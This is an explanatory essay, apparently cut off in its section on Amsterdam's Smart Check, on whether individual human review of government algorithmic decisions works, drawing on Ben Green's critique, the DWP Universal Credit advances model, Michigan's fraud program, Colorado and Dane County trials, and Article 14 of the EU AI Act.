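# Institutional alternatives to individual human review of algorithmic decisions

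## Why look beyond a person reviewing each decision?

Government agencies use algorithms to help decide who receives a benefit, which families a child-protection office investigates and whether a defendant waits for trial in jail. Some of these algorithms are fixed rules written into software, and others are statistical models trained on past cases. Many laws allow such systems only if a person reviews their decisions. Under individual human review, someone checks the algorithm's output in each case and can change it, before or after it takes effect. With an institutional safeguard, an organisation separate from the person handling the case checks whether and how an agency should use the system. It might do so through an impact assessment, a licence, an audit of sampled decisions or a court order. Proposals for such safeguards have multiplied partly because studies keep finding that reviewers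 miss errors and sometimes add new ones.

### Where the reviewer sits

People in Britain who claim Universal Credit, a benefit for those on low incomes or out of work, can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid new claimants 1.4 million advances in the 2024–25 financial year, worth £0.8 billion. Since May 2022, the department has used a machine-learning model to flag requests that may be fraudulent, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*.

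DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record of the tool, describes how the model uses data from the claim to estimate the probability that a request for an advance is fraudulent. If the model classes the request as high risk, a DWP employee reviews all the available information and approves or declines the payment. The employee does not see the risk score or know that the model made the referral. The department also refers some requests that the model rated low risk, so that employees do not treat a referral itself as a warning. Requests that no fraud control selects go through automatically.

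Staff review a claim after the model has selected it, so they can prevent an honest claimant from being refused, with a median delay of one day, but can't influence who is selected. A flag is not an accusation, and the department told Parliament that it uses no AI model to refer claims directly for fraud investigation (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the department is testing another model to pick Universal Credit claims for review, and that it again stresses that staff will make all the decisions.

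### What 41 policies ask of reviewers

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 documents that require or recommend this kind of review: 23 bills or laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about two disputed kinds of American risk score, one for criminal defendants and one for families reported for child neglect or abuse. He found them by searching for recent bills and laws on AI and privacy, following up academic and news coverage, and going through material from the vendors and managers of the risk scores. He sorted the documents by the main principle each one set for human involvement.

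Twenty bills and laws restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. The best-known is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right, with exceptions, not to face a significant decision "based solely on automated processing". Green thinks such restrictions protect very few people. In most high-stakes public systems a member of staff already makes the final decision, and where none does, an agency can escape the rule by having someone rubber-stamp the output. Many of these laws also let people request human review afterwards, but this helps only those who know of the right and can wait for the review.

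Another fourteen documents stress human discretion. Canada's directive on automated decisions, for instance, requires a person to make the final decision where the likely impact is high. All ten documents about the American risk scores are in this group, and they typically give an assurance that judges or social workers may depart from the score. Green argues that people often use this freedom badly. Police in London judged face-recognition matches to be correct at three times the real rate. When American judges depart from risk scores, they frequently do so to detain people who would have been released under the score.

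The last seven documents require review to be "meaningful". None defines the word precisely, but together they describe a reviewer who has authority to disagree, understands the algorithm and weighs all the relevant information. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when it is wrong, makes it harder to weigh that information properly. People may fail to act because the system raised no alert, or they may act on its advice despite contrary evidence. Green cites research in which the bias persisted despite both training and explicit instructions to verify the output. Explaining how the algorithm reached its answer does not reliably help either, and in some experiments it made people trust wrong recommendations more.

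Green's counts describe only the documents he collected, so they don't measure shares of the world's law. He found the documents by searching, and almost a quarter of them concern tools he chose because they were controversial. The general pattern has continued since his survey, though. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems.

### Two flaws

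Green concludes that people cannot reliably do the job these policies give them. If reviewers do not catch the errors, Green adds, requiring human review makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt and shifts blame for its failures from the leaders who chose it to the front-line staff who operate it.

Green's example of false comfort is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it must never change a sentence, and that if it does change sentences, it has to be good enough to justify doing so, which a judge's discretion cannot ensure.

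His example of shifting blame is from Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a false face-recognition match. The companies behind the technology blamed the officers, who may well have been careless but had not decided to buy the system. The police chief also blamed the officers, citing "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Cases like these show that blame can move in this way, but not how often it does. Nobody can count the systems that agencies would have dropped if they had not had a reviewer as reassurance. Some support comes from psychology, where In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a review by researchers in the field, reports strong evidence that people accept AI more readily when a human is involved, but much weaker evidence that the human reduces its risks.

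Green's empirical claim needs more qualification because results differ considerably between tasks. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The bias was weak or absent where experts did tasks from their own work, and several of the studies that found it had used online gig workers with no stake in the answer. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 100 experiments and found that adding a person improved results when people were better at the task than the AI and worsened them when people were worse. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a successor to that analysis, found that people working with AI did about half a standard deviation better than people working alone, but about a third of a standard deviation worse than the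 better of the person or the AI alone. An agency could therefore truthfully say that its staff decide better with the algorithm than without it, even if their review makes the algorithm's results worse.

### When a reviewer adds errors

An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose an algorithm makes 10,000 decisions, of which 1,000 are wrong. A reviewer checks them all, corrects 30% of the wrong ones and mistakenly reverses 5% of the right ones. The corrections remove 300 errors and leave 700, but reversing 5% of the 9,000 right decisions adds 450. The agency ends up with 1,150 errors, 150 more than if it had not paid for the reviews.

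This reviewer changes 750 decisions, which an agency could cite as proof that its staff think for themselves. Green notes that some European guidance treats very frequent agreement with the algorithm as a sign that review is hollow. But the override rate does not show that 450 of her 750 changes are mistakes.

Whether the reviewer helps depends on three numbers. Let *e* be the algorithm's error rate, *c* the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects and *r* the share of right decisions that she reverses. Review reduces the number of errors only if *c* × *e* is greater than *r* × (1 − *e*). With the same invented reviewer (*c* = 30%, *r* = 5%), the result turns on how good the algorithm was to begin with:

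| Wrong decisions before review, per 10,000 | Errors corrected | Errors added | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60 | 490 | 630 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 450 | 1,150 |
| 2,000 | 600 | 400 | 1,800 |
| 3,000 | 900 | 350 | 2,450 |

The reviewer corrects as many errors as she introduces when the algorithm is wrong about 14% of the time. If the algorithm is wrong less often than that, she introduces more errors than she corrects. This is a problem because agencies tend to buy algorithms because they expect them to be accurate. The calculation treats all errors as equal. If wrongly refusing a family money for food is much worse than paying someone who did not qualify, an agency might reasonably accept more errors overall in exchange for fewer wrongful refusals.

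Real reviewers may perform differently from the invented one, but "a human always decides" is no evidence of anything until someone has measured *c* and *r*. To measure them, an agency needs cases where it knows the right answer independently of the reviewer. DWP's published figures for the advances model do not meet this requirement. They count a referral as correct when the employee went on to refuse payment, so a mistaken refusal counts as a success for the model.

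### Errors that no single file reveals

Better reviewers would still face the problem of systemic error, a fault in a rule, dataset or model that produces the same kind of wrong decision in many cases. Between October 2013 and August 2015, for example, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer program to identify fraud and set penalties. The agency later re-examined 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made on its own. It still reversed 44% of the other 22,589, where the program had passed the file to an investigator.

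The investigators may account for part of the gap between 85% and 44%, although the two sets of cases could have differed in other ways. The reasons the investigated cases went wrong matter more here. Partway through the exercise, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gave reasons for the 6,872 reversals made by then among cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of these reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter.

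To see what averaging does, imagine a woman who earns $1,300 a week for six weeks, loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining seven weeks of the quarter. Her employer reports $7,800 for the quarter. Spread over thirteen weeks, that comes to $600 a week, so she seems to have hidden $600 of earnings in every week she claimed. An investigator who accepts the agency's method will find fraud in her file, and in the next file like it. A conscientious one might ring the employer and clear this particular woman, but the rule would go on producing the same accusation in other people's cases. It took the US Department of Labor, which disallowed the practice, to deal with the rule itself. (Most of the people whose findings the agency reversed had received money they were not entitled to. They had not set out to cheat.)

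Faults can be even harder to find in a statistical model, because there may be no written rule to question. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the British tool, compared age groups. Claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely as those aged 35 to 44 to have a request referred, yet their referrals were only 0.58 times as likely to end in refusal. The model was referring too many older people whose claims had nothing wrong with them. An employee who correctly approved one of those requests could not have noticed the pattern, which appears only when someone adds up thousands of outcomes by age.

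The figures for nationality are harder to interpret. Non-UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely as UK nationals to be referred, and staff refused referred claimants from both groups at about the same rate. The higher referral rate might reflect a real difference in the requests, but it also means that a larger share of honest foreign claimants faced a check. The department decided to retrain the model and keep using it in the meantime. One reason it gave was that a human always makes the decision. That is a weak reason for this kind of error, because the employee acts only after the model has chosen whom to refer.

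Working conditions can also discourage a reviewer from disagreeing with an algorithm. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examined the entry for Avola, a decision-support tool, in an algorithm register, which is a public list of the algorithms a government uses. According to the entry, the caseworker has the final say. A participant from a civil-society group pointed out that the entry could not convey the pressure on caseworkers, who may hesitate to disagree with Avola when they are short of time and would have to write a justification for quality-assurance staff to inspect.

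### When safeguards act, and what they can do

Some institutional safeguards apply before an agency starts using a system, some while it is running and some only after it has done harm. They also differ in what they can do. Some can only advise, which leaves the choice with the deployer (the agency or company that uses the algorithm, not the vendor that supplies it). Others can delay a system until the deployer completes a required step, forbid its use or compensate the people it has hurt.

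| When it acts | Safeguard | What it can usually do |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Duty on the agency to prove that the system works, as Green proposes | Delay; forbid if the proof falls short |
| Before use | Algorithmic impact assessment, a structured study of likely effects | Advise; delay where the law makes it a precondition |
| Before use | Vote by an elected body, or approval by a regulator | Forbid |
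| During use | Checks on a sample of decisions | Advise |
| During use | Independent oversight body | Advise; sometimes forbid |
| After harm | Court order | Forbid; compensate |
| After harm | Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints | Advise, including on compensation |
| After harm | Collective complaint for many people together | Depends on who hears it |

A safeguard that acts early does not necessarily have the power to stop a system. An impact assessment comes before anyone has been harmed, but an agency may be free to ignore it. A court can strike down the whole system, but it usually acts late. After a think tank and a campaign group brought a case, South Africa's High Court found the automated vetting of applicants for a social relief grant unconstitutional and invalid. The government has appealed, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely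 on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). In Michigan, the remedy was more than $20.8 million in refunds, which came two years after the agency had stopped letting the computer decide alone.

Looking at the whole system does not guarantee change either. The IMA, a British watchdog for the rights of European citizens in the country, took up concerns that the advances model might discriminate by nationality. IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records that the watchdog sought assurances from the department and closed the matter in August 2026 with no further action.

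Giving up individual review also has a drawback. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a person "in the loop", who approves each decision, from one "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. A person over the loop can oversee far more decisions but notices harm to any one individual late. An audit that finds a bias against older claimants in July is of little use to a 60-year-old whose advance the department wrongly refused in April, because she needs somebody who can reopen her case.

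## What should an agency have to prove before it uses an algorithm?

Green would require an agency to determine whether an algorithm belongs in a decision before it affects any claimant or defendant. For high-stakes uses, the agency would write a report justifying the algorithm and giving evidence for any human review it plans, and would then need approval from the public or an elected body. The report would first have to address whether the algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all. If it isn't, the agency couldn't use it, however good the human reviewers might be. If it is, the report would also have to address how people should work with it.

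### Is the algorithm appropriate at all?

The agency first checks whether the proposed use crosses a red line, meaning that no government should adopt it. Green's main examples are police use of face recognition and predictive policing, which many scholars and campaigners consider unjust even when the software is accurate. Better oversight doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse, because a surveillance system is harder to argue against when a reviewer removes its false matches.

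No experiment can determine where the red lines should go, and people disagree about them. While the EU was drafting its AI Act, 62 civil-society organisations asked for red lines in five areas, including border control and risk scores in criminal justice. The European Commission's proposal prohibited some practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, but Green notes that it classified most of the uses on the organisations' list only as "high-risk", which permits them under certain conditions. An agency that wants to buy a system is badly placed to settle such a dispute, so someone else has to draw the lines.

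If no red line applies, the agency asks how much discretion the decision needs. Green distinguishes rules from standards. "Pay the benefit if weekly income is below $400" is a rule, and software can apply it. "Act in the best interests of the child" is a standard, and an official applying it has to weigh goals that may conflict, in cases that nobody could sort into types beforehand. He concludes that a machine-learning model may suit a pure prediction problem but not a decision that balances a prediction against other considerations.

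The agency then asks how trustworthy the algorithm is, given what is at stake. Green calls an algorithm trustworthy if tests on the task at hand have shown its predictions to be accurate and fair, and if outsiders can inspect its source code, training data and development. Whether staff trust it is a separate question, since people often distrust accurate algorithms and trust flawed ones. The tests should be stricter when the stakes are higher. The agency must also be able to measure the outcome it wants to predict. The British model for Universal Credit advances would have trouble meeting this requirement, because DWP counts a referral as correct whenever an employee goes on to refuse the payment.

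Discretion and trustworthiness together give four combinations. The last column adds an example of each.

| Discretion needed | Trustworthiness of the algorithm | Who should decide | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | People, mainly or alone; the algorithm helps only where rigorous research shows a benefit | How much unemployment benefit someone is due for a given week, if the software averages wages over a quarter |
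| High | Low | People alone | A criminal sentence, with the COMPAS risk score on offer |
| Low | High | The algorithm, mainly or alone | The income tax due on a salary, if the employer has reported it correctly |
| High | High | People, mainly or alone; the algorithm helps only where rigorous research shows a benefit | Which families to investigate for child neglect, if the risk score has passed strict tests |

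Green does not assign cases to the four cells, so these placements are open to argument. COMPAS is in the second row partly because the Wisconsin court that allowed it also ordered that judges receive a list of concerns about it. The child-protection placement applies only if the score passes the tests. If it fails, the decision drops into the second row and the agency should stop using the score.

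The unemployment example could also move to a different cell, because software working from actual weekly pay might belong in the same cell as the income tax. So an untrustworthy algorithm is sometimes a reason to get better data rather than add a reviewer. Green treats the cells as the extremes of a spectrum, on which decisions that need more discretion require a more trustworthy algorithm. Where an algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, he accepts some human supervision but warns that too much could make the decisions worse.

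### Can people oversee it, and do decisions improve?

If people will work with the algorithm, an agency should have to prove more than its accuracy. Green wants evidence that people can do the oversight the agency has planned and that they make better decisions with the algorithm than without it. What counts as better depends on the purpose of the decision, but the usual measures are accuracy and fairness.

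An agency could show that an algorithm helps officials make better decisions without showing that they can oversee it. Suppose officials get 20% of cases wrong alone and 15% wrong with the algorithm, but the algorithm gets only 10% wrong by itself. The algorithm reduces the officials' errors, but the agency hasn't shown that they can oversee it, because the algorithm makes fewer errors without them.

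Green asks developers to test the algorithm first with lay people, in a laboratory or on a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. These experiments are quick, and nobody's liberty or income depends on them, so developers can see what mistakes people make when using the algorithm and test remedies. One remedy that has helped in some experiments is to make people commit to a preliminary answer before they see the algorithm's.

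Next, developers and the agency run laboratory tests with practitioners, such as judges or social workers, using whatever worked best with lay people. The agency may start using the algorithm only if the results suggest that decisions will improve and that people can do the job it has given them. It must also have a monitoring plan. The agency might track when staff override the algorithm and check the overrides for racial disparities. Green would also have it monitor whether staff still feel responsible for their decisions. He points to evidence that judges' use of risk scores changes over time, so an early result may not last.

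Lay people's behavior may not predict how practitioners will behave, since experts doing their own kind of work have sometimes shown little or no automation bias. A bad result in the first round could therefore rule out a tool that professionals would use well. Green partly allows for this by saying that developers could, strictly speaking, run experiments with practitioners only.

A laboratory test could also overstate how well staff catch errors, which seems the more worrying mistake. A social worker in a laboratory has no backlog and no manager asking her to justify each disagreement, so she may catch errors there that she would let through at work. Monitoring could reveal this, but only after the agency had begun using the algorithm on real cases. Green's sequence does not include a limited trial before full launch. Such a trial, run in one office with cases assigned at random to staff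 with or without the algorithm, would come closer to real conditions than a laboratory test.

### Who has to prove it?

Most of the policies Green surveyed assume that human reviewers catch errors, so they let an agency use an algorithm without knowing whether its reviewers do. Green would instead presume that human oversight is ineffective until the agency shows otherwise. If the agency can't, people go on making the decisions without the algorithm. The two approaches should lead to the same answer when good evidence exists, but to different answers when the evidence is missing or unclear, which will be often.

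Requiring an agency to prove that an algorithm helps before using it can keep a helpful algorithm out of use. Suppose officials get 20% of cases wrong alone and 17% wrong with an algorithm. If the agency tests 200 cases each way, it has only about a one-in-eight chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. To raise that chance to 80%, it would need about 2,600 cases each way, and still more to learn whether the benefit extended to a small minority group.

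After the small trial, a policy that presumes oversight works would let this agency use the algorithm. Green's policy would not, and some people would get wrong decisions that the algorithm could have prevented. But his policy would also block an algorithm that made no difference or did some harm, and a trial of 200 cases could easily fail to distinguish that algorithm from the helpful one. Which policy is better depends on how bad it is to adopt a harmful system compared with going without a useful one.

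### When nobody agrees on the right answer

To score people in a test, an agency needs to know which decisions were right. For some of the things that oversight is supposed to protect, there may be no agreed answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) gives the example of software that picks job applicants for interview. Its provider sets a fairness threshold that requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the most successful group's. Ten women and ten men apply, and three women and four men get interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the software fails the provider's test.

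The person overseeing the process may still judge it fair. The numbers are also so small that one more interview for a woman would have raised the ratio from 75% to 100%. The ratio wouldn't settle the matter in law either, because EU discrimination law has relied less on statistics than on context and judges' intuition. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that court decisions are even harder to assess, because nothing outside the legal procedure can establish that a judgment was correct.

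Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, write that fairness has several definitions and that no system can satisfy them all at once. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) notes that there is also no ground truth for "safe enough". *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) offers a partial answer, which is to make reducing risk the central aim of oversight. That works for an agency that can identify and count a risk, such as wrongful refusals of benefits, but someone still has to decide which risks matter and how much.

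This objection narrows Green's proposal more than it defeats it. It is strongest for decisions like sentencing, where he is already reluctant to allow algorithms. Many benefit decisions have a right answer that careful review can find, as Michigan's re-examination of its fraud findings showed. If nobody can say what protecting a right would look like, the agency has no basis for claiming that its reviewers protect it. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant.

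### Cost and the human baseline

Agencies may also lack the staff and money for these tests. Langer and colleagues compare two ways of checking human oversight. In the first, an auditor might use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has been trained, knows that people tend to over-trust the system and has a stop button. This is cheap, but it doesn't show whether the overseer notices errors. In the second, overseers monitor the system for a set period, and the auditor counts how many bad outputs they detect and correctly override.

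Such a study requires people trained in psychology or in how humans use computers, and its findings may not hold in other settings. Someone must also decide whether to repeat it after every software update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues write about developers and users of AI in general and worry especially about small businesses, but a small town council is unlikely to be much better equipped.

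As a compromise, they suggest starting with a checklist and running an empirical test if the results are not clear enough. That would save money, but a checklist can give a clear result even when reviewers miss most of the errors. Green limits the cost by applying his rule only when the stakes are high enough and by starting with the quick experiments on lay people. Agencies that buy the same product could also share their results, as far as their circumstances are similar. These measures have not yet made testing routine. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) still describes the criteria for compliance as difficult to put into practice.

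Another objection is that the proposal requires proof only for algorithms. If an algorithm falls short, people keep deciding alone, and nobody has to show that they decide well. Yet Green himself cites research in which algorithms made predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. An agency could reject a tool with an uncertain error rate and keep officials whose error rate is worse but unmeasured.

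Green only partly answers this. He says an agency that rejects an algorithm can still pursue other reforms, and that officials who decide alone still work within limits on their discretion. But those limits haven't had to pass a trial either. There is some reason to be stricter with software, since a faulty model can repeat one mistake across thousands of cases, while officials' mistakes vary more. But officials who share a bad rule can do the same, as Michigan's investigators did.

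To show that an algorithm improves decisions, an agency has to measure how well its staff decide without it, and this may be the first time anyone has checked. It would then be more consistent to judge the staff and the algorithm on the same evidence, and to keep the human process if neither is clearly better.

### What Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires

When Green was writing, no policy required agencies to test people and algorithms working together before deployment. US federal policy has since introduced testing before deployment for some uses. In Europe, Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight. The Act is in force, but Article 14 does not yet apply. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include education and public services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk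 under Annex I, which covers products subject to EU safety law.

According to the law firm Cooley, the dates come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026. The new timetable covers the main obligations for high-risk systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, so the duties on agencies that deploy these systems are also delayed.

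Once Article 14 applies, providers will have to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be in a position to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case;
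- stop the system safely.

Article 26 adds that the deployer must give the task to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14's requirements concern what overseers are able to do, and it does not expressly require anyone to measure whether they catch errors. On a narrow reading, a provider could comply by supplying clear instructions, a warning about automation bias and a stop button. Laux and Ruschemeier reject that reading, arguing that because the law requires effective oversight, a provider that never checks whether its warnings work has made the duty meaningless. Their argument is persuasive, but it is an interpretation of one word, and courts will have no Article 14 duty to enforce until the article applies.

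Even on their reading, a breach would be hard to prove afterwards. A single bad decision is rarely enough to show automation bias, and re-creating the conditions in an experiment would probably be too expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could, for example, check time stamps to see whether overseers had been paying attention. Under Green's proposal, the agency would have to produce its evidence before launching the algorithm.

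Official guidance has not settled the question. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) postpone advice on how to meet the high-risk requirements. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, they do make clear that human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk class. Laux and Ruschemeier still see a gap, because the Act has an exception for certain systems that are not meant to replace or influence a person's completed assessment without proper human review, and providers decide for themselves whether they qualify. A provider could therefore avoid the article that requires effective oversight by relying on a human review that nobody had tested.

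While the Act was still a proposal, some researchers called in The Parliament Magazine for randomised controlled trials of human oversight as part of the conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. They argued that nobody should put a system into use in a form that showed biases its overseers could not prevent. This is close to Green's burden of proof, but the final text of Article 14 contains no such requirement. Laux and Ruschemeier think that empirical testing could be the "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies will want to impose the cost on every high-risk system. They suggest instead that the Act's technical standards refer to the latest research on automation bias.

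Those standards may yet introduce some testing. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the German edition of a draft European standard on human oversight. It has one clause headed "Awareness of automation bias" and another headed "Testing for automation bias". DIN, the German standards body, published the draft in August and took comments until 7 October. If the final version obliges providers to run such tests, it will go beyond the awareness that Article 14 mentions. A test for automation bias alone would still fall short of what Green wants, because reviewers can avoid following bad advice and still make decisions worse by rejecting good advice.

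## What have tests of people working with an algorithm shown?

Meeting Green's burden of proof requires evidence that people decide better with an algorithm than without it. Few agencies have collected such evidence on real cases, and the results differ a lot. In a Colorado county, children seem to have come to less harm when social workers could see a risk score. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a risk score changed some bail decisions but had no detectable effect on crime or missed court dates. Amsterdam tested a model for screening welfare applications and then abandoned it.

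### Child protection in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2026, *Better Together?*) ran a randomised trial of a tool designed to help child-protection teams in a Colorado county decide which hotline reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. Social workers often have only minutes to make this decision. In the county, teams of about five meet each weekday morning to go through new reports, and they investigate about 30% of them. The trial lasted from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children.

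The tool gives each child a score from 1 to 20, which represents the likelihood that the agency will place the child in foster care within two years. That likelihood is under 0.5% for a score of 1 and 48% for a score of 20. The score depends mainly on the household's history with the agency, nearly all of which staff could already look up. The algorithm doesn't use the new allegation, so the team always has important information beyond what the score reflects.

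The researchers randomised households, and a family stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. In both groups, staff heard the full allegation before opening the tool. The tool displayed scores for only one group, showing those of all the children in the household with the highest most prominent. Staff did not have to consult or act on the scores, but they wrote them down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see them.

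Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records from the whole state. Unlike DWP's figures for its advances model, these records do not depend on the decisions of the staff who use the tool. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17, which narrowly misses the usual 5% significance threshold (p = 0.068). An index of six kinds of hospital visit that can point to maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower in that group (p = 0.046). The researchers had specified the six components in advance, but not how they would combine them. The tool probably did some good, though the 21% is a rough estimate.

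The teams achieved this without investigating more families, or more families with high scores. They seem to have chosen better which families to investigate. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the scores, compared with 6% when it hadn't. Notes from meetings where the team had seen the scores also mentioned more often who had custody and what was new in the family's situation. Grimon and Mills suggest that staff spent less effort searching a family's history and more on working out what the new allegation meant in light of it. The benefits were almost entirely in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

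The results on race are large but uncertain. Without the tool, Black children with below-median scores were 60 percentage points more likely to face an investigation than other children with similar scores, while with the tool the rates were about the same. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and the smallest group in this comparison had 23. The estimated gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also shrank by half or more, although none of these changes was statistically significant. An earlier draft reported a highly significant joint result, which the researchers later traced to their misuse of a statistics command.

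### Would the algorithm have done better alone?

The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because state law requires an investigation of some allegations whatever the family's history. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened in such a group. They ranked the children in the group without scores and supposed that the agency had investigated the top 30%. Where this matched what staff had done, they used the child's real outcome. For children whom only staff had chosen to investigate, Grimon and Mills assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the visit, which favours the algorithm. For children whom only the algorithm would have selected, they tried a range of possible benefits from an investigation.

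Even on these generous terms, staff with the tool did slightly better than the algorithm alone, unless an investigation brought implausibly large benefits. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance. But the algorithm alone would have selected significantly more Hispanic and low-income children for investigation than staff did without the tool, with no sign that this would have protected them better.

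The Colorado teams often departed from the scores with little sign that children were harmed as a result, which suggests that human oversight does not always fail. Among children with the top score whom teams decided not to investigate, later harm was nearly 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams worked without the tool, but only 0.1 above when they had it. If staff had been dismissing high scores carelessly, those children should have fared much worse.

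These results do not undermine Green's proposal, because the trial is the kind of research he asks for. But the trial also shows why findings about one way of involving people should not be assumed to apply to another. The Colorado teams made their own decisions as a group rather than reviewing a machine's. They used an allegation that the algorithm had no access to and a score that came with no recommendation. An employee who receives a proposed refusal, and has only the information the software used, is in a much weaker position to improve on it.

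### Bail hearings in Dane County

People arrested in Dane County soon appear before a commissioner, a court official who can release them on a signature bond, which costs nothing, or require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risk of a missed court date or a new crime, and another formula turns the scores into a recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a test in which court staff calculated the PSA for every case from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 but gave it to the commissioner in only about half of them, chosen effectively at random.

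*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. Commissioners moved modestly towards the recommendations. For example, among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, the share released on a signature bond fell from 58% to 45%. But when the commissioner had the PSA, 28% of defendants committed a new offence before their case ended, compared with 27% when the commissioner did not have it. Violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

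Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may not have sorted people well, because defendants with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than those with low scores. Cash bail may also have made little difference, since they estimate that only about 5% of defendants would offend or miss court on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If so, even perfect predictions could not have improved outcomes much.

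Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Triage Score* that this is a general problem with risk scores. A score predicts what a defendant will do if the court does not intervene, not whether intervening would help. Some high-risk people would offend whatever the court did, some would stop if it set bail, and bail would make others worse. The Colorado teams may have done well partly because they considered which families an investigation could help, as well as which had the highest risk.

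Another way to judge the PSA is to ask whether it made decisions more accurate. This is difficult, because if a judge sets cash bail, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done on a signature bond. Randomisation gets around part of the problem. Suppose that, in two random groups of 1,000 defendants, the judge makes these decisions (the numbers are invented):

| | Without the score | With the score |
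|---|---|---|
| Released on a signature bond | 700 | 680 |
| Released, then arrested again | 140 | 130 |
| Required to pay cash bail | 300 | 320 |

Random assignment makes the number of people who would offend if released about equal in the two groups, although nobody knows what that number is. With the score, the judge released ten fewer people who went on to offend, so ten more of the people given cash bail must have been people who would have offended if released. The judge set bail for 20 more people, so the other ten did not need it, and the total number of mistakes stayed the same. The method works only if the score affects defendants solely through the judge's decision, so defendants must not learn whether the judge saw it.

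In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analyzed interim data on 1,891 Dane County cases, all from one judge. Providing the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) did not change the judge's error rate. When shown the PSA's recommendations, the judge rejected about a quarter of them, apparently with good reason, since following the PSA every time would have led to more mistakes, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would have stayed out of trouble. The researchers also found that a large language model given the same job did worse than the judge.

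The court would have done just as well without the tool, though an agency could call this successful oversight because the judge kept a weak tool from doing damage.

The county did not wait for any of the final results. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), a memo from December 2019, announced that the county would provide the PSA for eligible defendants in custody generally from 3 January 2020. Griffin and colleagues reported their results four years later. The county helped produce the kind of evidence Green asks for, but he would have required it before the tool went into general use.

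### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam used a test to decide whether to adopt Smart Check, a model it began designing in 2019 to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. Caseworkers already did this, and more than half of the investigations they started found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more of the applications with errors.

The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. A flag didn't automatically lead to a refusal. According to *Researchworthiness*, the tool's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether the application needed investigating, a second would investigate and a third would make the final decision. The city also planned training on automation bias.

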